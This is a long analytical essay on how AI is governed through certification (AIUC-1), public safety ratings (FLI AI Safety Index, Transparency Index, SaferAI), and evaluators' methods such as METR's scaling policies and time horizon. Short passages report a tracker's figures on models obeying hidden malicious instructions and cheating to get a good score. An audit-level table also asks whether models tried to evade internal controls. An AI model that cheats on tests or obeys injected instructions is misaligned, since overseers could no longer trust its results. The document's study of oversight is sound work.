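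The AICPA deal is probably the more important of the two. Thousands of buyers already demand SOC 2, so those who want AIUC-1 can add it to the same request. Accounting firms also gain a new service to sell to existing clients, and their partners may recommend it before any buyer asks for it. The joint offering could lower the vendor's cost in the example and raise the share of buyers who ask, but it is too recent to show whether either has happened.

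Vendors' costs are also falling because companies that build their agents on ElevenLabs' platform start, according to Limebear, with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, got its voice agent certified in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. If the cost in the example fell by the same 75%, to $87,500, the threshold for the vendor with 40 deals would drop from 5.8% to about 1.5%. In practice the cost would fall by less, because a vendor still has to pay for the tests and the audit.

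### Who writes the requirements and who checks the auditors

AIUC owns the standard and decides what goes into it. It takes advice from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which had more than 60 corporate security leaders in February 2026 and more than 250 by August. Technical contributors include Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE, the law firm Orrick, Google Cloud and Cisco. The Cloud Security Alliance also helped write the standard, which its registry now displays.

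Certified companies have also contributed to the standard. ElevenLabs helps shape the requirements for voice agents. UiPath, which sells software that automates office work, became a founding technical contributor in November 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard* (2025). It later got its own certificate. KPMG announced its certificate and its entry into the consortium on the same day.

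It makes sense to involve these companies, since ElevenLabs presumably knows more about how voice agents go wrong than a law firm does. But ElevenLabs also benefits from requirements that match its own product, because its customers can then get certified more cheaply than a rival platform's customers can. Büthe and Mattli found the same advantage in product standards. There is no public evidence that ElevenLabs has skewed a requirement in its own favor. AIUC could make this easier to check by publishing who proposed each requirement and who objected.

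The auditors also depend on AIUC, which examines and accredits them for AIUC-1 itself, whereas an outside accreditation body examines certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) reports that it got provisional accreditation in the summer, then audited Cresta, a customer-service platform, while AIUC watched. AIUC had granted it full accreditation by November, when only a few firms had it.

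Watching an auditor at work is a sensible way to judge competence, and accreditors in other fields do it too, but AIUC has a commercial interest in the result. It needs enough auditors to handle its customers, and it can withdraw accreditation from a firm it finds difficult. An auditor who thinks AIUC's own tests are too easy has no higher body within the scheme to report this to. The British Standards Institution also audits vendors' policies and operational controls for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, but the outside accreditation it cites there is for ISO/IEC 42001.

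Public accounts also differ on how much power the auditor has. Limebear writes that the auditor weighs the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026) says it collects audit evidence, writes detailed reports and gives guidance on certification, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Fin's guide states that only AIUC can issue one. If Schellman and Fin are right, AIUC makes the final decision on certifying products it has tested against requirements it wrote.

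AIUC then sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most serious structural problem with AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business.

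AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC is hurt by the claim if it certifies a bad agent that then causes a loss. Kvist argues more broadly that any insurer loses customers to cheaper competitors if it exaggerates a risk, and has to pay the claims if it understates one.

That is an advantage over a certifier that sells only certificates, but its size depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Kvist told VentureBeat that the policies would rest on "the balance sheets of the big insurers". If those insurers paid 95% of a $2 million claim, AIUC would lose $100,000, which it might earn back from a few more certificates. The big insurers would still have a strong reason to demand strict tests, but only if they have the expertise to notice lax ones. AIUC does not appear to have published how it shares losses with them.

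The incentive also applies only to harms the policy covers. If the policy excluded attacks on third parties, for example, the insurance would give nobody a reason to test whether a certified agent would help a criminal carry one out. Losses above the policy's limit cost the insurers nothing extra, so the incentive is weakest for the largest disasters.

Kvist often cites the history of car safety, in which American insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and developed crash tests. He is right that the tests pushed carmakers to improve their cars. But insurers fund that institute and carmakers don't pay it for their ratings, whereas in AIUC's scheme the vendor is the customer.

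The vendor also has a good deal of control over the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Both he and Fin's guide tell buyers to read the full report and check that it covers the product they are buying. This is good advice, but it weakens the mechanism somewhat, since buyers ask for certificates largely because they don't have time for a long review. A buyer who looks only for the badge may end up with a certified chatbot and an untested agent that can issue refunds.

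### Do certified agents fail less?

There appears to be no public evidence that certificates make AI agents safer. Certification announcements report the number of tests, new certificates and new partners, which measure adoption. Measuring the effect on safety would require comparing how often certified agents and similar uncertified agents leak data or make unauthorised payments.

Simply comparing certified agents with uncertified ones would make the certificate look more effective than it is, because careful vendors are likely to get certified first. Following the same agents over time would be better. AIUC has the data for this, since it tests each product before the vendor fixes the gaps and again every quarter. It could publish average failure rates for the first test and for later ones without naming any vendor. But a vendor might have learned to pass AIUC's tests without making its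 agent much safer in real conversations, so AIUC would need to include attacks the vendor had never seen.

The process probably does lead vendors to change their conduct to meet a private criterion. A vendor that discovers in the first stage that it has no plan for a data leak has to write one, and a vendor whose agent gives away refunds during the tests has a reason to fix it. But no vendor says in its account what it fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical fix is a new safeguard or a new document.

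Evidence on insurance prices is missing too. In July 2025 Goldman described policies whose price would reflect how safe the system was, and Kvist expected agents that passed the audit to get better terms, much as drivers pay less for a car with airbags. These were only plans, and there seem to be no published premiums that would let anyone compare certified vendors with uncertified ones. If AIUC's own policies became cheaper with its certificate, that would mainly show that AIUC trusts its own tests. It would mean much more if an insurer with no connection to AIUC gave certified vendors a discount and kept it after a few years of claims.

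## How public ratings gain force through reputation

ElevenLabs and the other vendors with an AIUC-1 certificate applied for it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave an F to Mistral, a French AI developer that had not asked to be rated and could not withdraw from the ranking. Such a grade can still change a company's conduct if people the company depends on act on it.

The best-known study of how ratings gain force through reputation is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), for which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and staff at American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks these schools every year, with or without their consent. "Reactivity" is the sociologists' word for the way people change what they do because someone is measuring it. Many deans thought the ranking was a poor measure of legal education, but they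 worked to improve their rank because applicants relied on it and a school that fell a few places could lose some of its best students.

Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms in law school rankings. The first, commensuration, turns different qualities into a single number. A school that trains public defenders and one that trains corporate lawyers might rank 34th and 41st on the same list, and applicants take the gap seriously even if it comes from a few points. The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A school that falls in the ranking attracts applicants with lower test scores, which then pull its rank down further. Opinion surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of the score, and respondents who knew little about a school could fall back on its previous rank.

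Some schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Others found cheaper methods, such as putting weaker students into part-time programmes, where the magazine didn't yet count their test scores, or giving short jobs to their own unemployed graduates so that they would count as employed. The ranking changed what the schools did, though much of the change did nothing to improve legal education.

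### From law schools to AI developers

Letter grades suit the press because they fit in a headline. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and Reuters among the outlets that covered earlier editions of its ranking. Coverage can also misreport the results. An AFP report on the July 2026 grades, carried by NDTV, swapped two companies' positions, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. The trade press has also covered the grades for business readers, although eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

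A bad headline does a company little harm unless someone acts on it. Potential recruits probably have the most leverage, since few people can do frontier research and some of them care a lot about safety. If Larkspur, the imaginary developer, offers jobs to fifty researchers and five join a competitor because of its D grade, its executives will probably mind that more than a week of bad press. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But there seems to be no public evidence of how many researchers have turned down an AI developer because of its grade.

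Investors could treat a low grade as a warning of lawsuits or stricter regulation, but this effect looks weak. Every company in the July ranking got a C+ or worse, so an investor who wants a stake in a frontier developer can't choose a well-graded one.

The self-fulfilling loop is also weaker for AI developers. A law school's rank affects which students it attracts, and those students directly affect its later rank. An AI developer that loses a few recruits because of a D grade may do slightly less safety research, but most of what the Institute grades would stay the same.

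### How the AI Safety Index works

The grades come from the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on whistleblowing and another mainly on the company's legal structure. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged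 the six domain scores to get the overall score.

The last column of this table is a separate calculation, explained below.

| Company | Published score and grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of the six letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
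| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
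| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

Even the three leading companies did badly on existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy.

### Choosing indicators is choosing policy

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the Institute itself. One records whether a company answered the Institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI will be safe, and strong public support for it. The Institute organised the statement, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported.

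Grading companies on the survey is fairly easy to defend. A company that explains how it handles whistleblowers is more open than one that ignores the question, and outsiders can read the answers. Grading them on support for the Superintelligence Statement is harder to defend, because the statement takes a side in a political dispute. Someone who thinks a ban would hand the lead to less careful developers would count an endorsement against a company. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, between four and six current employees had signed, but no leaders had. The only chief executive to sign was Peng Zhang of Z.ai.

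Indicators that seem less political also involve choices. The summer edition added one on military use of AI, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A defence ministry might reward a developer for the same contracts. The choice of indicators also depends on what outsiders can see. The Institute says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. If Larkspur spent $50 million on guarding its weights without disclosing it, it could get less credit than a competitor that published a whistleblowing policy.

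The grouping of indicators into domains also affects the overall score, because each domain counts for a sixth of it, however many indicators it contains. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would count for about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators for about 1.7%.

### How much do the weights matter?

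Converting the published letters to grade points gives a rough check. On the Institute's scale a C- is worth 1.7, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F nothing. In the order of the table, Alibaba Cloud's six letters average

(0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 6 ≈ 0.68,

and Z.ai's average

(0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 ≈ 0.57.

Averaging the domain letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, although the Institute ranked Z.ai higher, by 0.88 to 0.87. The Institute appears to round scores down when it assigns letters, since OpenAI's 2.28 became a C when a C+ starts at 2.3. If it did the same for the domains, an F could stand for anything from 0 to 0.69, and the other letters could each cover a smaller range. Over six domains, these differences would be enough to explain the reversal without a mistake by the Institute. The averages are approximate for every company because they are based on letters,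 and all nine fall below the published scores.

One reviewer could roughly close a gap of 0.01 in overall score by raising a single grade one step. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+, the company's domain score would rise by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01.

The Institute's own two indicators may have decided fifth place. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the Superintelligence Statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Both companies got a D for information sharing, but a difference of 0.06 in the scores behind that grade would account for the whole gap between them. Z.ai, unlike Alibaba Cloud, had also signed the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that could have made the difference instead. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

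Changing the weights of the domains has larger effects in some parts of the table than in others. Suppose a reader cares mainly about current harms, where Alibaba Cloud has a C- and Meta a D-. On the other five domains, the letters average 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 1.12 for Meta. If *w* is the weight on current harms, Alibaba Cloud passes Meta when

1.7*w* + 0.48(1 − *w*) > 0.7*w* + 1.12(1 − *w*),

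which means when *w* is above about 39%. The Institute gives that domain 16.7%. A parent worried about what chatbots say to teenagers could reasonably prefer 40%.

The top three places depend much less on how the domains are weighted. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's. According to the Institute, OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, so it would come first if that domain counted for nearly everything, but almost any other weighting leaves the top three in the same order.

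### Has the Index changed what companies do?

Meta is the most obvious possible success story. It rose from sixth place with a D in December 2025 to fourth with a D+ in July 2026. Between the two ratings, it published a fuller safety framework and answered the survey. In December, Kulp (2025) had described it in *It's 'kind of jarring'* as the only American company that hadn't answered the survey.

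Meta's rise in rank is weaker evidence than it looks. Meta would have come fourth even with its old grade of D, which is worth at least 1.0, because the two companies previously just above it, Z.ai and xAI, scored 0.88 and 0.65 in July. The improvement in its grade is more interesting, but could have other causes. Meta changed its AI leadership in 2025 and revised its framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

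Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies had answered it, when at first there was little or no interest. But participation has stalled since December, when five of eight companies answered. Five of nine did in July, when Meta joined the respondents and xAI dropped out. In December, according to Kulp, Tegmark cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. If the Index caused that openness, it changed at least what Google disclosed.

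Four companies didn't respond to the July survey, but the Institute graded them anyway. Similarly, when Yale and Harvard law schools stopped cooperating with *U.S. News* in 2022, the magazine kept ranking them from public data, though it also gave less weight to the opinion surveys that schools had criticised. Prestigious schools could put pressure on their rater, and a leading AI developer might be able to do the same.

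Mistral told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, and told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. This criticism is fair for at least one indicator, which measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further). That is very hard for a developer that releases its weights. But open weights don't explain an F in five domains. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and hasn't done so, though releasing open weights doesn't prevent it from writing one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored higher.

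The clearest evidence against the Index's influence is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by July 2026. Each had promised in some form to stop if its models reached dangerous thresholds, and some then made a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in a revised scaling policy in February, although the Institute had been grading the company since 2024.

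These four companies also hold the top four places. Anthropic kept its C+ and got the best grade for its safety framework, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A weakened framework can still be better than none, and four of the five companies below the top four have none. Still, a company can give up a promise the reviewers consider vital and lose little or nothing in the ranking. The companies might have retreated further without the Index. They do the easy things the Institute asks for, such as filling in a survey, but have not kept the promise that is hardest to keep.

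### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best evidence that a rating changed AI developers' conduct comes from a university project. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models, such as where the training data came from and how much computing power they used. *Wan and colleagues* describe three editions in their latest paper, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

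| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

For the 2023 edition, the researchers collected public information themselves and let companies contest the scores. In 2024 they asked companies to write transparency reports, and 14 did. These reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, very likely because the researchers had requested them. Some of this information was easy to disclose, though. For example, several companies merely clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

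The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Six of the 13 companies also didn't supply a report, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises care with the comparison because the criteria changed. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon lost 2 points under the new indicators while Meta lost 29, so tougher questions alone probably don't explain Meta's fall.

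The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, all landed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If that is right, reputation mostly keeps companies away from the bottom. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may have asked for some of this information, so the high scores may partly reflect pressure from buyers.

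### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% on a criterion means the framework doesn't mention the practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

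Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. This result is useful for answering companies that call a criterion unrealistic, because at least one competitor has already committed to something better.

SaferAI's ratings also make it possible for companies to raise their scores without changing their safety practices. SaferAI grades what companies' documents promise, and it publishes its reasoning and a suggested improvement for every company on every criterion. A company could triple its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without hiring anyone or running new tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification,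 which supports the Future of Life Institute reviewers' finding about pauses.

A law school dean could look up how much each part of the *U.S. News* score was worth and spend money accordingly. SaferAI's detailed criteria let AI companies plan in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers choose their own weights in private, which makes their grades harder to game but also means Larkspur can't tell its board how much a better whistleblowing policy would improve its grade. The Institute partly makes up for this by listing ways each company can raise its score "with relatively modest effort".

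### Why raters disagree

Disagreement among raters is an older problem in ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six such raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings was 0.92.

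Anyone can eventually check a credit rating against whether the borrower repaid, but no comparable event settles whether a company was "responsible". AI safety ratings are similarly hard to check, at least until something goes badly wrong.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon split the disagreement among raters into scope, measurement and weight. Raters differ in scope when one counts lobbying and another leaves it out. They differ in measurement when both count labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much lobbying matters compared with labour practices. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect": a rater with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well in separate categories. The Future of Life Institute's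 reviewers could have the same bias if they grade one company in several domains, but outsiders can't check because the individual grades aren't public.

AI raters differ in scope. The Transparency Index covers energy use and training data, SaferAI looks only at safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute includes military contracts. Even within a single rating, how careful a company looks can depend on the test and on which of its models the rater picks. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, recently launched a public tracker of how models behave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, with those instructions succeeding 2.3% of the time. On a test of whether models cheat to get a good score, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash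 cheated 62.8% of the time.

Even so, AI raters may disagree less than one would expect. Eight companies appear in both the latest Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's July ranking, and the rank correlation between the two orderings of those eight is about 0.79. Eight companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the rankings are seven months apart. Both raters also reward disclosure, so they may agree mainly about which companies publish a lot. DeepSeek's position differs most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety.

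Some raters also share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers do the grading. When both rank Anthropic first on safety frameworks, their agreement is less convincing than if they had worked separately.

### Can disagreeing raters set a standard?

A company can comply with a specific criterion, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, but not with a rank, which depends on what other companies do. The Future of Life Institute and the Transparency Index both give credit for some form of outside testing, so a developer that arranges it and publishes the details can gain in both ratings, even if the raters disagree about everything else. Raters can therefore jointly set a standard where their criteria overlap.

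On other points, the ratings favour opposite choices. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Meta got full marks for access to its open model Llama 2, while Google and Anthropic got 33% for their closed ones. The Future of Life Institute asks whether companies stop users from removing safeguards, which favours closed models. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon worry that mixed signals like these discourage companies from investing in improvements, because they can't tell which ones the market will reward.

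People who rely on ratings could remove much of this confusion by asking more specific questions. If a researcher with three job offers says she wants to work for a "highly rated" developer, each company can choose which rating to cite. If she instead asks whether outsiders tested the company's last model before release, and for how long, the company has to answer or risk losing her.

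## How evaluators' methods spread across AI developers

A developer that lets outsiders test its model still has to decide what they should test, which score would cause alarm, and what the company would do about it. In 2023 very few people had worked on these questions. METR's staff had, and once they wrote down their answers, developers without their own could adopt them. A method can spread this way without pressure from customers or the press.

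Evaluators' methods spread faster because there are few experts, and they take their methods with them when they change jobs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise to evaluate AI have probably crossed paths with the people whose work they check.

Copying a safety policy also takes less work than writing one from scratch. If a developer's board wants a policy in six weeks, whoever writes it will read what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published, keep what looks workable, and hesitate to promise less than all three. A shared measure adds to the pressure, because if every competitor reports the same test, the developer has to report it too or explain why it hasn't.

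### The responsible scaling policy

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, described what it named a responsible scaling policy. In this document, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improve. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus until the model's safeguards have withstood a month of expert attacks.

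Although Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR published its general description, it credited ARC Evals in its announcement with originating the framework that inspired its own approach. Companies have little reason to give others credit, so this is strong evidence of METR's influence. Anthropic supplied much of the content itself, including its AI Safety Levels, a scale modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

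METR's influence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind is harder to isolate. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both documents have the same basic parts (dangerous capabilities to watch for, thresholds, and safeguards for each threshold), though neither company used METR's name for this kind of policy. By then both companies had other reasons to write a policy. A direct competitor already had one, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish theirs before its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The government's guidance for that summit began with "responsible capability scaling". The officials who chose the phrase had presumably read METR's or Anthropic's work, so METR may have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly through other people.

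Governments then did the most to spread the evaluators' methods. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

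The best evidence that the commitments influenced developers comes from signatories that had no framework in May 2024. Several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published one shortly before the Paris deadline. That timing suggests they acted because of the commitments, more than because of METR or a change in their views about risk. But the commitments did not lead Mistral to publish one.

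METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, also compares the companies' policies. A company writing its first policy can use it almost as a template. Legislators could use it too, and California, New York and the EU have since built duties around policies of this kind.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put the required safety procedures in place. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building dangerous AI recklessly.

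Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, a much more common situation than one involving a rogue state. OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There is no public evidence that Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, but exceptions can spread among developers just as commitments can.

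Anthropic can argue that if one careful company paused, a less careful one would take the lead. If that is right, the pledge was never very credible unless competitors made and kept the same pledge, and withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it later.

Either way, the norm had little force when it would have been hardest to follow. No outsider could make Anthropic keep its pledge. METR could have stopped cooperating in protest, but it would have lost the access its work depends on.

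The norm has held up better for reporting. Version 3.0 is built partly around Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes its models' dangers and why it considers them manageable. METR has reviewed several of these reports. When it reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

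A reviewer can assess a Risk Report as soon as it exists, whereas nobody could test the pledge to pause until a model came close to a threshold. However, a reviewer who finds the report's argument weak can only say so.

### The time horizon

Developers could adopt METR's time horizon more easily than a scaling policy, because using it commits them to nothing. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

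METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. Success generally falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

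If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the model completes a third of two-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon, which matters a lot to anyone who needs the work done reliably.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, the update METR published in January 2026, puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI listed the measure among the external evaluations it arranged for GPT-5. METR also used its horizon estimates for three Claude models when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, though it had not collected them for that purpose.

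Forecasters use METR's measure to project when AI could do weeks or months of work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic wrote in June that it was roughly four months. METR's main achievement here is probably that a government institute, a developer and a group of forecasters who worry about that developer can use the same measure when they argue about AI progress.

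But these estimates are less certain than they look on a curve. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes in August 2025, then raised the figure by more than half after revising its tasks and testing software. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

In May, just after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly all the long tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and a handful of successes or failures can shift the estimate by many hours. In June, METR said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

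The measure therefore became least reliable for the models people worry about most. If Larkspur had promised to stop at a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could have used METR's tasks in mid-2026 to tell whether it had reached that limit. METR also hasn't said that any particular horizon is too dangerous. The time horizon has changed how people describe progress, but there is little evidence that any developer has held back a model because of it.

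### A common scale for audits

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would also give audits a common scale. A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. This table illustrates what an auditor might be able to conclude at each level if a company called Larkspur claimed that its models had never tried to get around its internal controls.

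| Level | How the auditor works | What she could conclude about Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and looks mainly at one system | This model did not evade the controls in these tests, if Larkspur described the model and the controls accurately |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The records and interviews support the claim, including for models used only inside the company |
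| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The claim holds across the company, with few points resting on Larkspur's word |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception about anything material | Larkspur has not hidden a model or altered the logs in a way that would change the answer |

The scale would let a buyer or an official see at once that an AAL-1 audit gives little information about the rest of the company. It would also stop a developer from presenting a few days of testing as a full inspection, if someone checks the label. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit should expire when its assumptions stop being true, which for a frontier model could happen within days or weeks.

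Eleven of the 48 authors work for organisations that test, certify or rate products and companies, and some of these organisations would get more work if developers adopted the higher levels. The paper includes a disclaimer that authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it and don't speak for their employers.

The conflict of interest is real, but several of the proposals would also constrain auditors. For example, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a developer. They also want an outside body to oversee auditors, and standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient one.

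Evaluators have started to write their own standards through the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Its chair, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, is one of the 48 authors. The forum published AEF-1, the list of minimum operating conditions, which also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

METR has disclosed that its free use of companies' products and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR. It shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff.

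AEF-1 works through disclosure, so SecureBio could use it to report how little time it got with OpenAI's Astra, but not to get more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If all evaluators refused to work on those terms, developers would have to give them more time or release models without an outside test. But an evaluator that refuses alone may lose the work to another.

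### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. "Employee-like access" quickly became the standard for both companies, although nobody had defined the term.

Anthropic was the first developer to bring in an evaluator, METR, on these terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

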